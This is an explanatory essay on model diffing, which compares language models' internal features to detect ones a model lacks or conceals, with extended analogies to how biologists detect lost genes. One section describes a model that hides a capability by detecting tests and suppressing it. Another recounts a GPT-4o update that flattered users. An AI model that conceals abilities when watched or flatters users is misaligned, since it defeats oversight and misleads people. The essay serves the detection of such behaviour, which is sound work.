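# Comparing AI models with one another to find features that one of them lacks or conceals

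## What features are, and how a comparison could show that one is missing

A large language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the predictions are good, and no engineer chooses them or knows what most of them do. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a network computes. One of their methods is model diffing, in which they compare two models to find differences in their internals or outputs.

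Biologists find genes that a species has lost by comparing its genome with those of related species that all still have them. The same method might work on neural networks. If one model lacks an internal mechanism that several others share, or has one that none of the others has, people would want to know before relying on that model.

### Activations and features

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it then computes an activation for each token, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed once training ends. A model's activations over a whole set of inputs make up its representation of those inputs. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, which is why researchers speak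 of directions.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". We can pause the model's computation at the last token and compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If the sum is above some threshold when the subject is plural and below it when the subject is singular, the sum is a probe for grammatical number. The weights define a direction, and a feature is a direction of this kind that represents some property of the input or the planned output. In the simplest picture, the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input.

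It is uncertain how much of a network represents concepts as directions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish the weak claim that models represent some concepts this way from the strong claim that they represent all concepts this way. The strong claim is false for some models. For example, several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single direction. The field also has no settled formal definition of a feature.

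### Superposition

Looking for features in individual neurons, the single numbers in the list, mostly fails because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

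Levine illustrates the interference between features with five features in a plane, their arrows 72 degrees apart. When the first two features are on at full strength, reading off the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the second arrow points partly the same way. The error is tolerable as long as few features are on at once. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

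*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, in which a single number stores two on/off features as the first minus the second. A rule that reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second is wrong only when both are on. If each feature is independently on in one input in a hundred, both are on in one input in ten thousand, and the rule accounts for about 99% of the variation in each feature. A linear probe, which reads features with a weighted sum, accounts for at most half, however rare the features are. A low linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

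### Sparse autoencoders

The feature directions do not come with the weights, so researchers have to estimate them. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of strengths *z*, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, holds a dictionary of learned directions and adds them up, each multiplied by its strength, to give an approximation *x̂* of the original activation. Training lowers the following loss, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives in equivalent notation:

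$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is a penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. The 𝔼 stands for an average over many activations. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions and worse approximations. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few strengths.

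Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be wrong. The dictionaries also leave a good deal out. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into OpenAI's GPT-4, so that the model ran on the dictionary's approximation of its activations. Its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

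### Circuits and steering

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out one computation. The best-known example comes from a small network that researchers trained to add whole numbers the way a clock adds hours, so that 9 and 5 make 2. The network learned to turn each number into a rotation and combine the rotations, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers had not specified this method and understood it only afterwards. Levine concludes from such cases that several algorithms can fit the same training data equally well, so two networks with equally good scores may behave differently on inputs unlike any in the data.

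Finding a feature does not show that the network uses it. A probe may detect a property that the later layers don't use, and probes can read many properties even from networks with random weights. Researchers test whether a feature is used by intervening on it. One way is steering, in which they add the feature's direction to the activations, or subtract it, while the model runs and see how the output changes. In the example of the keys, adding the right direction makes "are" more probable relative to "is". In several chat models, a single direction controls whether the model refuses a request, and researchers can turn refusal on or off by adding or subtracting that direction.

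A model can have a feature but barely depend on it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on neurons that respond to French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million weights and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. Both models had the detector, but the larger one hardly depended on that neuron, perhaps because others served the same function.

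### Fine-tuned copies and other families

What a comparison can reveal depends on how the two models are related. Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), then fine-tune it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a typical process, in which the company trains the base model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weights so that highly rated responses become more likely. The fine-tuned model therefore starts from the base model's weights. The two usually have the same layers and activations of the same length, and *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning leaves most of the internal structure in place.

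Models from different families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, are pretrained separately. They may split text into different tokens and have different numbers of layers, and the thousandth number in one model's activation doesn't correspond to any particular number in the other's. Before Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) could compare a Llama model with a Qwen model in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, they had to work out which stretches of tokens covered the same text.

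Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) illustrates the contrast with an analogy. An editor checking a new edition of an encyclopedia against the old one needs only a change tracker if both are in the same language, but needs a bilingual dictionary if the new edition is in French. Researchers have tried to build an equivalent of this dictionary for AI models, called a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that they train on two models at once.

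### Why one model is not enough

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on a single model, gets a million latents and labels every one. The result is an inventory of the features that are present. A building inspector who lists everything in a house will notice a missing smoke alarm only if the inspector also has a list of what a house should contain. Nobody has such a list for a language model. The researcher can probe for a particular feature, but must think of it first.

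Behavioural tests have the same limit. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and fuel their anger. The standard evaluations had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of candour. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days later, and concluded that its evaluations would not catch everything.

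Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a comparison with the previous version could have caught the change, but this is conjecture because they did not run the comparison. The danger was also partly foreseen, since people at OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy for some time, although they had no test for it. The argument for comparison is stronger when nobody has thought of the behaviour at all.

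A second model gives an inspector a reason to expect features that the first may lack. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and compare it to how programmers review software by reading only the lines that have changed since the last version. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature in the OpenAI model that governs refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They found no match for it in the DeepSeek model, which readily attempts such text when a user asks. A list of the DeepSeek model's features alone, however long, could fail to show that this one was missing. The differences that a comparison finds still need further investigation. Anthropic warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of features that only one model has, of which a small fraction may matter.

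### Absent, unused and concealed features

A feature can be "missing" from a model in three senses. An absent feature is one that the model does not represent, like Portuguese for a hotel receptionist who never learned it. An unused feature is one that the model represents but does not act on, as when a receptionist understands guests speaking Portuguese but never does anything with what they say. A concealed feature is one that the model represents but acts on only when nobody is testing it or asking, as when a receptionist denies knowing Portuguese and fails the manager's language test, but sells what the guests say to a rival hotel.

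A model that lacks a feature, one that has it but doesn't use it, and one that conceals it can all look alike on a test. Examining their activations can in principle separate the first from the other two, since an absent feature leaves nothing there to find. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, may have an unused feature. It represents the days of the week in a clean circle, yet Shi and colleagues report that it answers only 8 of 49 test prompts about days correctly. The study that found the circle did not include interventions on it in that model, so it remains unknown whether the model uses it. Telling an unused feature from a concealed one requires knowing how the model behaves when it is not being tested, which is hard to observe if the model is concealing something.

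The knowledge that a model conceals may well be present in every model, in which case a comparison finds no gap. The concealing model may differ instead in having a mechanism for hiding it, such as a feature that detects signs of a test and a circuit that suppresses an ability in response. A search for concealment therefore looks for model-exclusive features, which a method finds in one model but not in the other, as well as for gaps.

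### The argument in five premises

The suspect model is the one suspected of lacking or concealing a feature, and the reference models are the ones researchers compare it with.

1. Competent models that learn from similar data share most of their features.
2. Researchers can tell which feature in one model corresponds to which feature in another.
3. The reference models do not share the suspect model's gap or its concealment.
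4. A feature without a match is really absent, and the method has not merely missed it.
5. The absence or presence of the feature bears on how the model behaves.

Therefore, if the suspect model lacks a feature that the reference models have, or has one that they lack, the difference is evidence about how the suspect model will behave, including in situations nobody has tested.

The first premise creates the expectation of a match. If models shared few features, an unmatched one would not be unusual. The third premise concerns whether the reference models provide independent evidence. Ten reference models that all descend from one base model may have inherited the same gap from it, and their agreement is then little better as evidence than a single model's result. If they all conceal the same thing in the same way, the mechanism that conceals it will look like a normal part of any model.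 The fifth premise links a model's features to its behavior, and this link can depend on whether a feature is amplified or suppressed. In the Llama model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for American exceptionalism that had no match in Qwen. Amplifying it produced strong assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so the feature's presence is weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

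The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold in 59% of cases. In practice they are not independent. Counting the features two models share requires matching them first, so any estimate for the first premise already assumes the second. The results also show the same missing match whether the autoencoder never found a feature, the researcher failed to match one it found, or the model lacks the feature.

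## How biologists find genes that a species has lost

A search for a gene in an animal's genome can find nothing because the animal lacks the gene, because the sequencing missed that stretch of DNA, or because the gene has changed too much for the search program to detect. Biologists have ways to tell these cases apart, though some of their mistakes took years to correct.

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, which biologists write as a string of four letters (A, C, G and T). Most of the genes discussed below encode proteins. In animals, the coding part of a gene is usually split into several pieces, called exons, with non-coding stretches called introns between them. Cells read the coding sequence three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one building block of the protein or for "stop".

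Biologists infer that a species has lost a gene from how it is related to species that still have it. If humans, dogs, elephants and chickens all have a gene and mice do not, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had it and the mouse's lineage lost it. Otherwise the same gene must have arisen separately in each of the others. The chicken serves as an outgroup, a species whose lineage split off before the others diverged from one another. Without an outgroup, biologists often can't tell whether one species lost a gene or its relatives gained it.

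### Finding where the gene should be

Genes that descend from a common ancestral gene are homologues. *Quest for Orthologs in the Era of Biodiversity Genomics* (Langschied, Bordin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds by the event that separated them. Orthologues arise when one species splits into two, and paralogues arise when a gene duplicates within a genome. Suppose a gene in an ancestor of humans and mice duplicated into X and Y, and both species inherited both copies. Human X and mouse X are orthologues, while human X and mouse Y are paralogues. If mice later lost X, a biologist searching the mouse genome for a gene similar to human X would find Y and miss the loss.

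Kirilenko, Munegowda and colleagues (2022), in *TOGA integrates gene annotation with orthology inference at scale*, describe a program that guards against this error. It starts from an alignment between the genome being studied and a reference genome, often the human one, whose genes biologists have already mapped. Alignment software finds matching stretches of DNA and joins them into chains when they appear in the same order in both genomes. A human gene may have several chains. One leads to its orthologue, and others lead to paralogues or to processed pseudogenes, which are mostly nonfunctional and arise when a cell inserts a DNA copy of a gene's transcript into its genome.

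TOGA then must identify the orthologous chain. Older methods compare coding sequences, which natural selection keeps similar even between distant paralogues. TOGA relies mainly on the introns and the DNA around the gene, where most mutations are harmless and accumulate freely. In such DNA, humans differ from other placental mammals by at most 0.55 substitutions per site, so parts of it still align. Paralogues that duplicated before the species split often differ by more than one substitution per site, and at that distance only their coding sequences align. A chain that also aligns in the introns and surrounding DNA is therefore probably the orthologous one.

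Biologists also use synteny, the conservation of gene order along a chromosome. If most mammals have genes A, B and C in a row, and the mouse has A and C with no recognisable B, researchers can look for B or its remains between A and C. But genes sometimes move, so TOGA treats synteny as a minor clue. Kirilenko and colleagues trained its classifier on known human and mouse orthologues and deliberately included many that had changed position. The classifier was nearly perfect on rats, dogs and armadillos. It missed 12 orthologous chains in rats. In these chains, the introns had changed an unusual amount and rearrangements had disrupted the surroundings. TOGA still found these genes but labelled them as probable paralogues.

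Once the program has found the right place, it maps the exons and checks them for inactivating mutations. A frameshift, for example, inserts or deletes a number of letters not divisible by three, which changes how the cell reads every triplet after it. Other mutations create an early stop signal, damage a splice site (the boundary at which the cell cuts out an intron), or delete an exon or the whole gene.

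### Intact, lost and missing

Researchers assemble a genome from many separate reads, and the result usually has gaps. TOGA therefore distinguishes genes that show damage from genes for which too little sequence is available. The rules below come from the current version, TOGA2, as described by the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC), which displays TOGA2's results in a genome browser. The rules apply to transcripts, the versions of a gene that a cell copies out.

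| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully intact | The whole reading frame is free of inactivating mutations |
| Intact | The middle 80% of the coding sequence is present and free of inactivating mutations |
| Partially intact | More than half of the coding sequence is present, and the middle 80% shows no inactivating mutation |
| Missing | Less than half of the coding sequence is present, and the middle 80% shows no inactivating mutation |
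| Uncertain loss | The middle 80% has at least one inactivating mutation, but the evidence is too weak for "lost" |
| Lost | There is strong evidence against a working protein, typically several inactivating mutations |

The rules focus on the middle 80% because damage near either end may alter only the tips of the protein. A gene labelled "missing" may be intact but lie in a gap in the genome sequence.

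The number of genes counted as lost depends heavily on the boundary between "lost" and "uncertain loss." *De Novo Genome Assembly for an Endangered Lemur Using Portable Nanopore Sequencing* classifies a gene as lost if it has at least two inactivating mutations in at least two exons. Of the 19,414 genes that TOGA processed in the lemur, 647 were classified as lost, 3,008 as uncertain losses and 124 as missing. Counting the uncertain losses as lost would raise the total from 647 to 3,655.

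TOGA classifies a gene as lost only if every transcript at every orthologous position is lost. In the guinea pig lineage, for example, the stretch of DNA that holds the gene *STRC* has multiplied. The copy in the original position no longer works, but one of the newer copies does, so a researcher who checked only the original position would wrongly report the gene as lost.

Kirilenko and colleagues measured how often TOGA wrongly classifies genes as inactivated, using 11,161 genes that another database lists as conserved in mice, rats, cows and dogs. TOGA misclassified between 12 and 22 of them in each species. At that rate, a genome of 19,000 genes would have about 20 to 40 false losses. The test used well-conserved genes in good assemblies, and errors are likely to be more common elsewhere.

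The method also has a limited range, because introns and the regions around genes no longer align beyond about 0.6 substitutions per site. With the human genome as reference, TOGA found an average of about 17,800 genes in placental mammals other than apes, but only about 13,100 in marsupials and egg-laying mammals. Kirilenko and colleagues advise choosing a reference from within the group under study. TOGA also can't find any gene that the reference lacks, and they recommend combining several references to reduce this problem.

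### Losses that go with poor eyesight

Repeated losses of a gene in species with similar habits can reveal more about its function than a loss in a single species. An animal that lives underground hardly needs its eyes, so mutations that break eye genes no longer reduce its chances of leaving offspring and can spread. A gene that breaks repeatedly in such animals and rarely in others probably has a role in the eye. In *Vision-related convergent gene losses reveal SERPINE3’s unknown role in the eye*, Indrischek, Hammer and colleagues (2022) used this reasoning to search for unknown eye genes.

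The team compared 49 placental mammals. Ten of them, from seven separate lineages, had poor eyesight: four burrowing species, three echolocating bats, the mouse, the deer mouse and the prairie vole. Each scored below 1 on a scale of the finest detail an animal can resolve, compared with about 13 for an African elephant. For each of 13,172 genes, the team computed how much of the reading frame remained intact in each species, and counted the gene as lost if less than 60% did. Using a statistical test that accounted for how closely the species are related, the team found 68 genes that tended to be less intact in the poor-sighted group. It kept those that at least three of the seven lineages had lost, then dropped two that the latest gene catalogue no longer listed, which left 29.

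Several of the 29 were known eye genes, including some for lens proteins, but 15 had no studied role in the eye. As a control, the team screened for genes lost mainly by sharp-sighted relatives of the ten. This screen found only two genes, neither with a known function in the eye, so the method does not find eye genes for just any choice of species.

A high rank did not prove that a gene functions in the eye. The top gene, *TSACC*, is active specifically in the testis, and Indrischek and colleagues judged it unlikely to serve the eye. They turned to the second, *SERPINE3*, which nobody had studied in an animal or in cells. All ten poor-sighted species except the mouse, the deer mouse and the vole have lost it. *SERPINE3* stayed among the top eight genes when the team changed the acuity threshold or defined poor vision by the number of known vision genes a species had lost.

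The team then used TOGA to extend the search to 430 mammals. It found the gene inactivated in 70 of them and traced these cases to at least 18 separate losses, mostly in lineages that rely on senses other than vision. A few species that lack a working *SERPINE3* do not fit this pattern, including sloths, which see fairly well, and the cape elephant shrew, which is active by day and has large eyes. The team proposes that these losses happened in ancestors that burrowed or were active at night. This is plausible, but nobody can observe how those ancestors lived.

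The team tested the gene directly by disabling it in two independent lines of zebrafish, deleting the transcription start site in one and introducing a frameshift in the other. In the first line, 4 of 5 adult fish had notches in the iris, and in the second, 13 of 20 did. Their retinas had all the usual layers, but the layers were disorganised and contained displaced pigment cells. The gene therefore affects eye structure in fish. Its role in mammals is less certain, because zebrafish express it in support cells of the retina, whereas mice and humans seem to express it in the pigmented layer behind the retina.

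### Losses outside genes

Most of the genome does not code for proteins, but some of this noncoding DNA changes so slowly that selection must be preserving it. Many of these conserved elements are enhancers, which switch on nearby genes in particular tissues. These elements have no reading frame to check for damage, so biologists have to establish that the sequence itself is gone.

Hiller, Schaar and Bejerano (2012), in *Hundreds of conserved non-coding genomic regions are independently lost in mammals*, used synteny to find lost non-coding DNA. They started with 231,653 conserved elements in the human genome that each aligned to at least one outgroup, such as the opossum or the chicken. They then looked for mammals in which an element was missing but the DNA on either side was present and in order.

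Most of their procedure was meant to rule out false absences. They searched for losses only in seven species with good assemblies (mouse, rat, guinea pig, cow, horse, dog and elephant). They rejected a case if the assembly had a gap between the flanking sequences, because the element might lie in the gap. They also rejected it if anything similar to the element appeared elsewhere in that species' genome or in raw reads left out of the assembly. For the shorter regions, they looked for a single read that ran from one flank to the other without the element, and found one in 99% of cases.

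These filters left 13,085 elements that at least one of the seven species had lost. Of these, 619 were lost independently in at least two lineages. One of the 619 is an enhancer that rats and guinea pigs lack. When Hiller and colleagues put the human version into mouse embryos, it switched on a marker gene in the spinal cord, in a pattern like that of the nearby developmental gene *GDF11*.

If every element were equally easy to lose, about 234 would have been lost exactly twice, but 590 were. Elements lost repeatedly tend to be shorter and evolutionarily younger, and they probably act in fewer tissues. Some may therefore be lost repeatedly because species can easily do without them, not because those species share a way of life. This is why a screen like the one for eye genes needs its control group.

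Aligning genomes to a reference genome cannot reveal what the reference species itself has lost. To find human losses, Hiller and colleagues repeated their analysis with the mouse genome as the reference instead of the human genome. They found 35 elements that both the human lineage and another lineage had lost.

### The "missing" genes of birds

In 2014 two teams reported that birds had lost hundreds of genes that other vertebrates keep. Lovell and colleagues listed 274 after searching the genomes of 60 bird species, and Zhang and colleagues listed 640. Both teams proposed that whole blocks of neighbouring genes had broken up or disappeared during evolution, as recounted in *Revisiting avian ‘missing’ genes from de novo assembled transcripts* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). The evidence looked strong because it came from many species and included synteny, the shared arrangement of genes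 on chromosomes across species.

In *Hidden genes in birds*, Hron, Pajer and colleagues (2015) objected that some of the 274 genes were not missing. They study how chickens make blood, and they already knew that one gene on the list, *LPPR2*, existed in chickens. They reconstructed two more, *MMP14* and *MRPL52*, by pooling large numbers of raw sequencing reads from public archives. They also recovered eight genes from a separate list of 89 genes that Lovell's team had found in other birds but not in chickens.

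All of these genes were unusually rich in the letters G and C. Sequencing laboratories usually copy DNA many times before reading it, and the copying reaction works poorly on long runs of G and C. These stretches yield few reads, so assembly programs leave them out. Sixty genomes sequenced in similar ways can therefore all appear to lack the same gene.

Lovell, Wirthlin and colleagues (2015), in *Response to Hron et al*, replied that three recovered genes out of 274 was an acceptable error rate (1.1%). The other eight recovered genes had come from a list in which they had less confidence. They pointed out that the 274 lie in blocks in other vertebrates, and doubted that every gene in those blocks was rich in G and C. They also worried that some of the recovered sequences were paralogues. Hron and colleagues had offered evidence against this, including a family tree that grouped *MMP14* and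 *LPPR2* with their orthologues, but they could show the expected gene order only for *LPPR2*, and only in part. Hron and colleagues agreed that the vast majority of the 274 were probably really missing.

Later work made that much less likely. Yin and colleagues merged the two lists into 806 genes and searched for them in transcripts from chickens, ducks, geese, pigeons and zebra finches. Transcripts come from active genes, and researchers can piece them together without a complete genome. They found matches for 671 genes in at least one species, including 446 in all five, and no match for the other 135. However, they searched with human proteins and accepted the most similar bird sequence if more than 40% of its amino acids were identical. If a bird had lost the orthologue but kept a paralogue, this procedure could have counted the paralogue as a match.

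Huttener, Thorrez and colleagues (2021), in *Sequencing refractory regions in bird genomes are hotspots for accelerated protein evolution*, examined the locations of genes that seem to be missing from birds. Of 15,135 genes common among vertebrates, they could not find 1,026 in any of eight bird genomes. Most of these clustered in 14 regions, which coincided with regions very rich in G and C. The bird genes that researchers had found in those regions tended to be too short, as expected if the sequencing had captured only fragments. The clusters remained when the team extended the analysis to 75 bird genomes, so adding more species of the same quality did not solve the problem.

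The team also confirmed four of the hidden genes by experiment. One of them, *SLC2A4*, encodes a protein that moves glucose into cells in response to insulin. Birds have this gene, so its absence cannot explain why they have high blood sugar and respond weakly to insulin. Researchers who had failed to find the gene in birds had given that explanation.

In 2021, much better genomes became available for three kinds of duck. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Three chromosome-level duck genome assemblies provide insights into genomic variation during domestication*, used them to recheck 571 of the genes. In the mallard, they found 89 with complete structures, 240 that matched genes they annotated as paralogues, and 108 that had similar sequences that were not well annotated. They found nothing similar for 133. After they added the genes that had earlier been found in transcripts, only 10 remained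 unaccounted for, and they concluded that the evidence did not support the idea that birds lack these genes.

The counts don't fully support that conclusion. If the 240 matches are paralogues, birds may have lost the orthologues, as originally claimed. In its final tally, the team also counted most of the 133 genes absent from the new genome as recovered from transcripts, so either the genome is still incomplete or some of the transcript matches are wrong. Many of the losses reported in 2014 were false, but the number of real ones remains uncertain.

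### Predicting when a gene becomes unrecognisable

Even with a perfect genome sequence, biologists can wrongly conclude that a gene is absent, because the sequences of related genes drift apart until a search program can no longer distinguish their similarity from chance. Weisman, Murray and Eddy (2020), in *Many, but not all, lineage-specific genes can be explained by homology detection failure*, devised a test for this problem and applied it to lineage-specific genes, which biologists find only in one group of related species. Such a gene may be new, or it may have homologues outside the group that the search failed to recognise.

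The standard search program, BLAST, gives each pair of proteins a similarity score. If a protein changes at a constant rate, its expected score *S* falls roughly exponentially with the evolutionary distance *t* between the two species, with a variance σ² around that value:

$$S(t)=L\,e^{-Rt},\qquad \sigma^2=L\left(1-e^{-Rt}\right)e^{-Rt}$$

*L* depends on the protein's length and *R* on how fast the protein changes. Weisman and colleagues estimate both from species in which the gene has been detected, and they need at least two besides the starting species. They then extend the curve to a species in which the search found nothing and compute the probability that the search would have found a homologue if one were there.

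For an invented protein with *L* = 200 and *R* = 2, the expected score is about 74 at a distance of 0.5 substitutions per site. A search through all the proteins of a yeast species requires a score of about 37, so it will almost certainly find the homologue. At a distance of 1, the expected score is 27, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the search will miss the homologue about 98% of the time. If gene order (synteny) narrows the search to one candidate, a score of 24 is enough, because a single comparison produces fewer chance matches than thousands do.

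The team tested 155 genes that occur only in baker's yeast and its closest relatives. For 55% of them, the chance of detecting a homologue in the nearest outside species was below 5%, and for 73% it was below 50%. Among 1,278 genes specific to *Drosophila* fruit flies, the figures were 46% and 76%. In each of the six groups of yeasts and insects studied, only 10 to 20% of the lineage-specific genes had a detection chance of 95% or more. A biologist who uses this test calls a gene a candidate for novelty only if a homologue should have been detectable but none was found. As a control, the team applied the model to genes that do have detectable homologues outside the group, and more than 97% of them had a detection chance above 95%.

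A low chance of detection does not prove that a hidden homologue exists, because a truly new gene that is short and changes fast would also have a low chance. The team therefore used synteny to look for homologues of the yeast genes that detection failure could explain. It identified the corresponding position in an outside species for 19 of these genes and found a homologue there for 11 of the 19.

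Failing to find a homologue outside the group is also inconclusive when the model predicts that one should be detectable. Twenty-five yeast genes looked new for this reason, but the team found homologues for 12 of them when it checked the expected positions. One was *SPO13*, for which the model had predicted a nearly 100% chance of detection. A burst of rapid change in one lineage could explain this result, because the model assumes that a gene changes at a constant rate.

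### When an unrelated gene does the same job

A species can lose a gene but keep its function if an unrelated gene takes over the same job, which biologists call non-orthologous gene displacement. A standard example is phosphoglycerate mutase, an enzyme that carries out one step in the breakdown of glucose. The human enzyme requires a small helper molecule. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* uses an enzyme that works without the helper, has a different structure and shows no sign of common descent with the human one. A search of the worm's genome for an orthologue of the human gene would therefore find nothing, even though the worm can carry out this step. Biologists usually suspect displacement when they find a gap in an otherwise complete pathway that the organism evidently uses.

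Something similar can happen to enhancers. Hiller and colleagues give the example of the *yellow* gene in fruit flies, where a new enhancer can arise elsewhere and make the old one redundant before the old one disappears. The old sequence is then truly gone, but the gene may remain active in the same tissue.

### Checking an inferred loss

Biologists can check an apparent loss in several ways, each of which deals with a different error.

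1. **Look for the mutation in independent data.** Sequencing errors can imitate broken genes. In one assembly of the Antarctic fur seal, Kirilenko and colleagues found inactivating mutations in 56% of the genes, which no living seal could have. For *SERPINE3*, Indrischek and colleagues generally accepted a mutation only if it also appeared in a second assembly, of the same or a closely related species, or if raw reads supported it. Two species of tenrec, for example, lack the same five exons, and the deletion has the same edges in both.

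2. **Make sure the place is there and the gene is not elsewhere.** The neighbouring DNA should be present and free of gaps. The search should also cover the rest of the genome and the unassembled reads, since genes move and duplicate.

3. **Use a method with different weaknesses.** Long sequencing reads now avoid many of the old assembly errors, as Hilgers and Hiller (2025), in *Linking phenotype to genotype using comprehensive genomic comparisons*, explain. Transcripts can reveal genes that an assembly lacks, but only if they come from the right tissue. More than half of the 446 bird genes that Yin and colleagues recovered in all five species were active mainly in particular tissues in chickens.

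4. **Ask whether the gene would still be recognisable.** The calculation of Weisman and colleagues can estimate this for a species that seems to have lost a gene, provided that enough of its relatives still have it. If the expected score is below the threshold, an empty search is weak evidence.

5. **Look for other signs of decay.** A gene that no longer matters to the animal should change more freely than a working one. In the okapi, the steenbok and the fox, *SERPINE3* seemed to carry damage, but selection on it had not relaxed. Indrischek and colleagues therefore made these species exceptions to their rule that one confirmed mutation was enough.

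6. **Test what the loss does.** Hummingbirds have lost *FBP2*, a gene for a muscle enzyme that takes part in making glucose, and they lost it at around the time they evolved hovering flight. Hilgers and Hiller describe an experiment in which researchers reduced the gene's activity in muscle cells from a bird. The cells broke down more glucose and used more oxygen, as one would expect if the loss had helped hummingbirds meet the energy demands of hovering.

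## Shared ancestry, convergence and whether the models compared are independent

Biologists expect a species to have a gene because its ancestors had it, and the same reasoning applies to some language models. A fine-tuned copy starts from its base model's weights, so if both models have a feature, the copy almost certainly inherited it. Biologists call this kind of similarity homology. Two models that different developers pretrained from random weights have no common ancestor. If both have a feature for French text, each learned it separately because it helped to predict French text. Biologists call this convergence, as when bats and dolphins evolved echolocation independently.

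What a missing feature means depends on how the models are related. If a base model has a feature that its fine-tuned copy really lacks, fine-tuning removed the feature or changed it beyond recognition, so researchers can look for the cause in that one stage of training. They can also examine the base model directly, so they don't need an outgroup to tell a loss from a gain.

If a Llama model has a feature and a Qwen model lacks it, that difference alone is not evidence that the Qwen model ever had it. The Qwen model's training data may have given it little reason to learn the feature, or it may do the same job in another way. The gap is surprising only if models trained on similar data nearly always learn the feature, and one reference model is too few to establish that. Suppose *n* independent models all have the feature, and that before checking them we considered every possible frequency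 of the feature among such models equally likely. The probability that the next model has it is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 86% for five models. If the five are copies of one base model, they count as roughly one observation, and the probability is only about 67%.

The nearest precedent for this use of biology is a set of rough notes by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). Olah compares convergent evolution to universality, the tendency of separately trained networks to form the same features and circuits. Universality concerns internal parts rather than abilities such as flight, the familiar kind of convergence. Two networks with the same feature are therefore more like two species that evolved to use the same chemical, and two with the same circuit are like two lineages in which the same mutation arose. Olah calls the analogies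 speculative, and they don't form a single scheme. Features correspond to genes in one analogy, neurons correspond to genes in another, and weights correspond to DNA in a third. The notes don't discuss lost genes.

### Where the comparison with genomes breaks down

Features have no counterpart to a gene's position on a chromosome. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) makes this point about attention heads, the components of a layer that draw information from other tokens. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so head 1 in layer 3 of one model may do the job of head 7 in layer 3 of another, even if the two models have the same design and training data. Fine-tuned copies are an exception because they keep their base model's numbering.

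Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond: by what they do, how deep in the network they lie, when they appear in training, how they connect to other components, and where they lie in weight or activation space. Of these, the connections between components are the closest to synteny. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It works together with a head that attends to the previous token, for example, so finding one narrows the search for the other.

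Trott also studied attention heads in Pythia models, a family of open research models, that attend to the previous token. The models came in four sizes, with nine versions of each size that differed in their random starting weights. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, but their depth in the network varied considerably more. When a head appeared was therefore a better guide than its depth to which heads correspond across models.

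Activations are more like RNA transcripts than a genome because they depend on the input, much as transcripts come only from active genes. A comparison that uses only English news text could miss a feature for Welsh poetry or one that responds only to a secret phrase. The weights are closer to a genome because they determine everything the model can compute, but researchers cannot read a list of features directly from them.

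Training also has no close counterpart to the selection that preserves a gene. Mutations keep arising in every lineage, so a gene that stays intact in many species for a hundred million years is almost certainly useful. A fine-tuned model, however, can keep a feature it has no use for. Some training procedures shrink all weights a little at each step, which can gradually remove unused features, but a short fine-tuning run may barely affect them. A feature that a model never learned also leaves no remains comparable to the broken reading frame of a lost gene, so researchers cannot confirm its absence that way.

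*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that biology's comparative methods would need substantial reworking, because networks lack true inheritance mechanisms and developmental constraints. This is right about separately pretrained models, but fine-tuned copies inherit their weights more faithfully than any animal inherits its traits. Trott's results on timing also suggest that training follows a fairly regular course, at least within one family of models.

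### Why related species are not independent data

The third premise, that the reference models do not share the suspect model's gap, is doubtful when the models are related. Evolutionary biologists faced a similar problem when they compared traits across species. Felsenstein (1985) showed in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* that these biologists were often counting the same evidence several times.

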